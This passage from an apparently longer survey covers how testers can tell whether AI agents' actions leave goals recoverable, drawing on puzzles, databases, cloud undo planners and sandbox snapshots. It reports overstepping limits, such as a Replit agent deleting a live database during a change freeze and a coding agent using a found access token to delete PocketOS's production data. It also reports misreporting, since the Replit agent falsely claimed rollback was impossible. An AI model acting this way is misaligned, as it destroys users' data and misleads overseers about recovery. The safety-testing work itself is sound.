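Other questions ask which of two states is safer, or whether every successful run must pass through a certain state. The study used seven small environments, including a slippery grid, a river-crossing puzzle and a reservoir whose water level must stay within limits. For each type of question, it selected up to 20 cases likely to be difficult, and each language model answered each case once.

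On average, Qwen3.5 was wrong 15% of the time, Gemma 4 31B 30% and the very small Gemma 3 1B 57%, compared with 49% for random answers. Finding dead ends in a set of states was the hardest type of question overall. The table shows the share of correct answers for this type and for choosing the best action.

| Environment | Qwen3.5: best action | Qwen3.5: dead ends | Gemma 4 31B: best action | Gemma 4 31B: dead ends |
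|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| River crossing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Water jugs | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Transport | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Stock trading | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Job scheduling | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reservoir | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Each question about dead ends has two possible answers, and the study aimed for equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 0.50. In the reservoir problem, Qwen3.5 almost always picked the best action but did no better than guessing on dead ends. On the slippery grid, the opposite happened. Each score rests on at most 20 answers, but differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. A model can therefore choose actions well without being able to tell whether a state is a dead end, and vice versa.

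The test covers only the facts that an explanation might contain, such as "this move leads to a dead end". A model must get such facts right to explain decisions reliably, but it may do so and still give the wrong reason for what a particular policy did. According to the study, a model that chooses the best action in separate test states also may not reach the goal if it controls the whole run.

### Avoiding dead ends while acting

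Sokoban is a natural test of whether a model avoids making its goal unreachable, because a box pushed into a corner stays there. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) also describes a less obvious trap, in which a box is against a wall and can't be pushed to any target from there. Mistakes are especially harmful when a model commits to several moves at once. *PACE* (2026) points out that one wrong series of moves can make a Sokoban puzzle permanently unsolvable, whereas a player can always undo mistakes in a sliding-tile puzzle.

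In a deterministic world, a valid plan never passes through a dead end, so a model that solves a Sokoban task has avoided every dead end in it. Failures are harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 30 of its 45 Sokoban tasks in the test by Corrêa and colleagues, but the total doesn't show whether it pushed boxes into corners, tried to walk through walls or stopped too early. Avoiding dead ends also doesn't always require much foresight. In Spanner, where the worker can't turn back, it is enough to pick up every spanner on the way.

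The online test by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues doesn't isolate this ability either. It records whether a model tried an invalid action, ran out of steps or stopped before reaching the goal, but not whether a valid action had already made the goal unreachable. In three of its five domains, Blocksworld, Gripper and Logistics, the model can undo its moves, so no valid action can make the goal unreachable.

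A tester could directly measure whether a model avoids dead ends by running a planner after every valid action and noting when the goal first becomes unreachable. A puzzle with one box on a 10 × 10 grid has at most 9,900 arrangements of player and box, so a program can classify all of them in advance. The tester could also ask the model whether the same states are dead ends, which would show whether models that recognise a dead end also avoid it. With dozens of boxes, the planner would be unable to classify some states.

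Some text games track whether the player can still win. TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures, stores a list of actions that would complete each part of a quest and marks a part as "untriggerable" when it can no longer happen. During play, its environment also stores the current winning sequence of actions. If a quest requires a particular apple and the player eats it, a tester could see which command lost the game. The tester would still have to check how the engine determines that a game is lost, because an engine that follows only one route might mark a game as lost when another route remains.

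Commercial games usually provide less information. *TextQuests* (2025) consists of 25 classic Infocom adventures, run from their original files. In *Playing With AI* (2026), six chatbots play one of these games, *Zork I*, which awards points as a rough sign of progress. A player who has destroyed an object needed later can keep collecting points, so the score doesn't show whether the game can still be won.

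Asking a language model whether a game can be won has not been a reliable substitute for a planner. In *ByteSized32* (2023), GPT-4 played 96 generated text games and was told to report a bug if a task seemed impossible. It reached the end of 17 games, reported a bug in 34 and wrongly treated 16 as finished, while the other 29 crashed. Its verdicts agreed poorly with those of human judges, so the researchers used the human verdicts. Current models play far better, but their verdicts would still need to be checked against those of people or a planner.

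## Agents that act in software: what an oracle for recoverable states would need

Language-model agents now run shell commands, change databases, fill in web forms and manage cloud servers. Nobody has written a planning model of everything such an agent can affect, so a tester who wants to know whether an agent's mistake was repairable has to model the relevant part or settle for a partial oracle.

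### What the earlier oracles take for granted

The exact oracles described so far need a complete description of the state, known effects for every action, a failure or goal condition, and a finite set of actions. The rules of a puzzle provide all of these, but ordinary software provides only some.

| Where the agent works | State | Effects of actions | Failure or goal condition | Choice of actions |
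|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Files and running programs, but not other machines | Depend on the program that the command starts | Exists if someone has written tests | Any text |
| Database | Tables and rows, which a tester can read in full | Well defined, unless a change triggers other code | Easy to write as a query | Any query, unless the agent has a fixed list of functions |
| Browser | The page, but not the website's server | Depend on the website and the browser | Often only what the page displays | Clicks and any typed text |
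| Cloud account | Resources that the provider lists, but not its internal backups | Documented, with some side effects | Easy to write for listed resources | A fixed list of operations with many possible settings |

Even on one machine, a saved state must contain both the files and the memory of running programs, as Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox*. If a tester restores only the files, a program that is still running may rely on contents that are no longer on the disk.

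The same action can also have different effects in different places. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) entered a draft into a web page, closed the tab and restored it. Chromium and Firefox brought back an unsaved draft from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three brought back a draft from a rich text editor. A model that gives "close tab" the same effect everywhere would be wrong for some of these cases.

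Often no one has specified the failure condition. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) examines agents that do damage while carrying out harmless requests. In 31 cases (35.6%), wording such as "clean up" or "only the final version" led agents to delete or overwrite the originals. The users probably wanted to keep them, but an oracle can't classify the loss as a fault until someone has specified what must be kept.

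An unlimited choice of actions is less of an obstacle, because a plan made from a short list of commands is enough to prove that a state was recoverable.

### A migration with eight states

For a small task, a tester can supply everything that an exact oracle needs. Suppose that, as part of a migration, an agent has to retire an old database table. At the end, a backup of the table must exist, the table must be gone, and its users must have received a notice. The model has one yes-or-no variable for each of these and four actions:

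- Back up the table, which is possible only while the table exists.
- Drop the table, which deletes it with all its data.
- Restore the table, which is possible if the table is gone and a backup exists.
- Send the notice, which nobody can take back.

| Backup exists | Table exists | Notice sent | Fewest steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | 3 |
| no | yes | yes | 2 |
| yes | yes | no | 2 |
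| yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 0 |
| no | no | no | dead end |
| no | no | yes | dead end |

Suppose the agent starts in the state in the top row, sends the notice, drops the table and then tries to make the backup. The error message appears at the backup command, but the oracle works backwards and finds that no plan existed by then. Before the drop, two steps would have been enough. The fault was the decision to drop the table, which turned a solvable state into a dead end.

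Sending the notice was also irreversible, but it was not a fault, because the goal required it and remained reachable. Dropping the table is correct once a backup exists. An oracle therefore has to judge each action together with the state the agent takes it in. A list of dangerous commands would flag every drop, including the one the task requires.

### A snapshot that the model leaves out

Suppose the hosting company keeps a snapshot of every deleted table for 48 hours, and the tester's model omits this. Adding one action to the model, "restore the table from the host's snapshot", makes both dead ends solvable. The agent can restore the table, back it up and drop it again, which takes three steps if the notice has gone out and four if it has not. Dropping the table too early then only adds two steps.

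Suppose the agent instead reports that the data are lost and stops, and the snapshot expires two days later. Under the original model, dropping the table was the fault, and nothing the agent did afterward counts as one. Under the corrected model, the agent could have reached the goal until the snapshot expired, so the fault was failing to restore the table in time. A developer using the original model would sensibly teach the agent to make backups first, but would not discover that it gives up too early.

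The corrected model must also track time, because the same three values describe a solvable state after 47 hours and a dead end after 49. If restoring from the snapshot can fail, no plan is certain to succeed after the drop, so under a worst-case standard the drop is again a fault.

### Wrong beliefs about what can be restored

Real agents have made this kind of mistake. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* notes that the false claim delayed the recovery.

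In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. PocketOS kept the database with the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab describes the incident on Railway's blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume (a virtual disk) that held the database. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. The deletion also made the backups seem unavailable.

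According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Railway's first replies indicated that it could not recover the database or any backups. It later restored the data, apparently in full. Railway keeps offsite copies in case of disasters, even for customers who have not set up backups. Railway's staff misjudged what they could recover, even though they had far better access to the system than the agent had.

Another Railway customer then made the opposite mistake. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reported losing business records to a command that deletes a whole group of tables. The customer cited the PocketOS case and asked Railway to check its disaster backups, but was told that those cover the deletion of a volume, not a command inside a working database. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes a service that covers accidentally dropped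 tables, but only if the customer has enabled it and only for a limited period.

A realistic model of the migration would therefore have to include the host's backup arrangements. These aren't visible in the database, so the tester would need to find out separately which deletions each backup covers, whether it is active and when it expires.

### Undo checks for cloud operations

Cloud accounts are closer to a planning model than most software, because the provider publishes a fixed list of operations. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*, proposed using a planner to return an account to an earlier state. Data61 (2014) released a tool of this kind for Amazon Web Services (AWS):

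1. The administrator sets a checkpoint, and the tool records the state of the account's resources.
2. The administrator makes changes.
3. If something goes wrong, the tool translates the recorded state and the current one into PDDL. A planner then looks for operations that lead from the current state back to the checkpoint.

A planner helps because undoing changes one by one may not work. For example, attaching a disk to a running machine is easy, but detaching it can cause problems.

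No plan can bring back a disk that no longer exists, so the tool first marks a disk as deleted and only deletes it once the administrator commits the changes. The customer keeps paying for the disk until then.

The same kind of model can also show in advance which operations are undoable. *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (Weber, Wada et al., 2013) explains that if every operation is undoable, administrators can undo any sequence of them. But its check covered only some of the states in which an operation is possible, so it could approve an operation that is not always undoable. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba et al., 2016) fixed this problem.

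They use a contingent planner, which can observe facts during a plan and choose actions based on what it finds. It begins with every state the operation might have produced, and its plan must lead from each one back to the state before the operation. In one of their test problems, a satellite switches off an instrument. Switching it on again loses the calibration, so the satellite has to turn to a calibration target and then back. The plan must first observe where the satellite was pointing to determine how to turn back.

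Daum and colleagues tested a model of 35 AWS operations. Checking all of them took about 15 seconds, and every verdict was correct. The only operation that could not be undone was creating an autoscaling group, a set of machines that grows and shrinks with demand. This result probably depends on the delayed deletions, since NICTA (2013), where the work began, describes completely replacing irreversible operations with provisional ones until the user commits.

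Undoability can be too strict a test. In the migration model, backing up the table is not undoable because no action deletes a backup, though it isn't dangerous. Daum and colleagues therefore also define a weaker property. An action is rectifiable if later actions can restore everything that was true before, even if something new remains. Creating an autoscaling group, making a backup and sending the notice are all rectifiable. Dropping the table is rectifiable when a backup exists, but not otherwise. They also tried to compute the states in which such an action is rectifiable, but this proved much harder, and they obtained only partial plans in a few domains.

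All of these guarantees cover only what the model includes. Data61 lists some exceptions for AWS, where stopping a machine changes its public name, internal address and startup time. A planner can therefore report a complete undo while another program is still trying to reach the machine at its old address.

### Testing recovery claims for agents' tools

Many agents use outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for tools. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 MCP tools into five classes by their broadest effect.

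| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 |
| R2 | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4 | Irreversible, for example because outsiders receive data | 115 |

More than half of the tools that change anything are labelled irreversible. But Waghmare and Sufi drafted these labels with AI assistance, and the labels don't measure how often agents do lasting damage. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools, also with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the draft. Most of the others were more severe, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change. An oracle that relied on such labels would often depend on the judgement of whoever assigned them.

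Carrying out the undo procedure gives better evidence. Waghmare and Sufi recorded the state, ran a tool, tried to reverse its effects and compared the results:

- In the version-control system Git, undoing an ordinary commit restored everything they measured. When a merge was in progress, the same procedure restored the files but lost the record of the merge.
- In the database SQLite, dropping a newly created table usually restored the earlier state. If the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table remained.
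- If someone had added a row to the new table in the meantime, dropping it also destroyed that row.

In the last case, the database looks as it did before the agent acted, but someone has lost work. Restoring a saved copy of a file also erased a colleague's later edit in all eight tests. A procedure that merged the versions kept the later edit and removed the agent's in the four tests where the edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Returning to an earlier state is therefore the wrong goal when several people use a system. The tester has to specify which later changes the recovery must preserve.

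### Branching from a saved state

If an agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, a tester can save the sandbox's state and try different continuations from it, much as in a game simulator. In both cases, one success proves that the state was recoverable, but failures don't prove that it wasn't.

Saving and restoring state has become fast. In coding tasks, Dong and colleagues found that E2B, an existing sandbox system, took 1.07 seconds to save its state and 0.42 seconds to restore it. Their own system, DeltaBox, took about 0.011 and 0.002 seconds. It records only what has changed since the last snapshot, which was on average about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files.

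Running the agent again takes far longer than restoring a snapshot. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from intermediate states of failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. With one agent, they examined 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 continuations per run. If each continuation took 30 steps of five seconds, 331 continuations in sequence would take about 14 hours. Restoring the snapshots would add about two minutes, even at E2B's speed.

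Shen and colleagues estimate the agent's probability of success from each point in a run. Their "point of no return" is the earliest step from which this probability stays below 15%, with 95% confidence at each tested point. By their formula, 16 failures and no successes are enough to establish this for one point. They found a point of no return in all 47 runs.

Such a point may still be recoverable, because the estimate measures V^π, the value for the tested agent, while recoverability depends on V∗. A coding agent can usually undo its edits and start again while it has steps left, so many of these states were probably recoverable. Fresh starts often worked, and restarting at the best measured point would have raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%.

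Shen and colleagues also tested whether a language model can find the decisive step by reading the record of a run. They asked four models to mark the first mistake. The researchers then measured the success rate before and after 95 of the marked steps and found no drop at 64. Only 7 of the models' 162 labels were on the step with the largest drop. Some of the marked steps may have been real mistakes that the agent usually corrects later. But restarting at them slightly reduced the expected success rate, so they were poor guides to where the run was lost.

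Even in these closed environments, Shen and colleagues could exactly reproduce only 70 of 94 runs, because the others printed values that differed each time. They cut off network access, which kept every effect inside the snapshot.

Branching can itself cause harm if the agent has network access. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent whose framework restores an earlier checkpoint after the agent makes a bank transfer. When the agent retries the transfer, the language model generates a new reference number, so the bank accepts the request as a second payment. A tester who tried 331 continuations this way might make a new transfer with each one.

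### What a check of the final state leaves open

Some benchmarks check only the final result, so they don't need to determine whether a state is recoverable. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, compares the database at the end of a conversation with the intended one. AppWorld simulates everyday apps and runs tests on their final state, including tests for unwanted changes. These checks accept any route to the right result, but when an agent fails, they don't identify the decision that made that result unreachable.

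In the migration example, a final-state check fails an agent that dropped the table without a backup. It also fails an agent that sent the notice and then stopped, although that agent was two steps from the goal and had destroyed nothing. It passes an agent that dropped the table too early but recovered it from the host's snapshot. A developer might still want to correct the early drop, since the next host may keep no snapshots.

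These benchmarks would still be good for building a stronger oracle, because the tester can read the whole simulated database and the agent has a fixed list of functions. After each call, a program could save the database and search for further calls that still lead to the intended result. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the simulated customer can also change the environment, so a worst-case oracle would have to treat the customer's actions as outcomes the agent does not control.

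### Transactions that delay the irreversible step

Developers can also make more states recoverable. Databases have long used transactions, groups of changes that become permanent only when the user commits them. Until then, a rollback cancels them all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to an agent's whole task. The system commits only if the result meets the required conditions. Otherwise, it reverses the intermediate effects or compensates for them.

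Several systems are designed to undo an agent's actions. GoEX, proposed in 2024, combines an undo function for language models' actions with limits on the damage they can do. *POLAR* (2026) describes two others, STRATUS and SagaLLM. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, records its actions in order so an undo agent can reverse them. It decides whether to keep a change by measuring the severity of the problem. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these in reverse order after a failure. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the environment and the agent's context together, but keeps information from the failed attempt so the agent can avoid repeating it.

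If rollback is reliable, a tester has to judge only the commit instead of every step. Every state before the commit is at least as recoverable as the starting state, because the agent can return there in one action. Suppose the agent in the migration drops the table inside a transaction without making a backup. The goal is still reachable, and the fault occurs only if the agent commits.

This works only if no action bypasses the transaction. One SQLite tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested commits each change before it returns, so a later rollback cannot undo it. The PocketOS deletion bypassed a similar safeguard, the deletion delay in Railway's dashboard. Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that the system schedules the deletion, notifies the administrators and destroys the data only if nobody cancels within 48 hours. After the incident, Railway added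 the delay to its API.

Compensation is weaker than rollback. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that one recovery system, Planarian, depends on compensating actions being available and succeeding. A refund may return the money for a mistaken order, but the customer may already have missed a deadline because of the mistake. Whether the resulting state counts as recovered depends on the goal the tester set.

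### Whether agents recognise irreversible steps

Safeguards matter because agents do not reliably pause before such steps. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that a model with no special training for the tasks made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks. The model asked before two thirds of its deletions, but rarely before sending or moving something. After training on similar tasks, it made no destructive calls without confirmation and solved at least 99% of the tasks. The study counts missing confirmations, so some of the 94 calls may have been what the user wanted.

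Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, used an exact oracle to measure agents' decisions in 60 small invented worlds. An agent may read some records and then travel back in time once to change the past. Under one rule, whatever it has read stays true, so reading a record can make a necessary change impossible.

In one world, a dance can take place only if a dragon's head was on the performers' van and the agent sends them to the right gate. There is a 70% chance that someone left the head behind. The agent can go back and load the head unless the agent has already seen a photo of it still in the hall. The best policy is to read the notice that names the gate, ignore the photo and load the head, which always succeeds. Looking at the photo first reduces the probability of success to 30%.

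A solver computes the best achievable probability of success before and after every decision, so it can measure how much each decision lowers that probability. The table shows the results for the 30 worlds in which the best policy leaves a harmful record unread.

| Model | Runs in which it read the harmful record | Success rate | Harmful reads with notes on what each record locks |
|---|---|---|---|
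| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% | 81% |
| Best possible policy | 0% | 91% | 0% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading a record locked nothing, so their losses came from overlooking the locks. A general reminder under every record reduced their harmful reads to between 1% and 6%, even though it didn't identify the harmful record. The three models could therefore work out what a record would lock, but they did so reliably only when reminded at every record.

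The time-travel rule is artificial, but reading can have consequences in real software too. For example, opening a message may send its author a receipt. A model in which every read is harmless could therefore miss a fault.

### How far exact oracles can reach

The case for exact oracles is strongest for services with a readable state and a short list of documented operations. The cloud checks took seconds, and Zhang's solver scored every decision in thousands of runs. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) presents another exact check, for whether an agent's execution can be safely restored or branched. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, this check requires a complete record of the execution and a model of the relevant policies.

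These results suggest that an incomplete model is a bigger obstacle for such services than search, as in the cases of the lost merge record, the forgotten disaster backups and the changing machine addresses. Testers can run an undo plan in a copy of the system to see whether it works, but that wouldn't have revealed the disaster backups to someone who didn't know they existed.

The case against exact oracles concerns messages, payments and other people's systems, but irreversibility itself is not the difficulty, because a model can represent it. The migration model contains a notice that nobody can withdraw, and a single variable that never changes back is enough to represent that. Similarly, if a customer list must never leave the company, sending it leads to a failed state, and an oracle can find the last point at which the agent could have avoided that state.

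The objection is much stronger when recovery depends on how other people respond. Suppose an agent sends an invoice to the wrong customer. The customer may ignore it, pay it or forward it to a lawyer, and the tester can't list every possible response or inspect the customer's systems. Under a worst-case model that allowed every response, almost every later state would count as unsafe, just as every moving truck was unsafe when brake failures were unlimited.

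Payments can fall on either side of this line. If the only requirement is to get the money back, and the payment service guarantees refunds for 30 days, the tester can model the refund like any other operation. If the money has gone to a stranger's bank account, recovery depends on a person's decision, which no documentation describes.

For an agent that does both kinds of work, a tester can model the internal systems in detail and treat every uncertain outside action as final, like a commit. The oracle can then determine whether the agent could still have avoided sending the wrong invoice, but not whether someone could have repaired the consequences.
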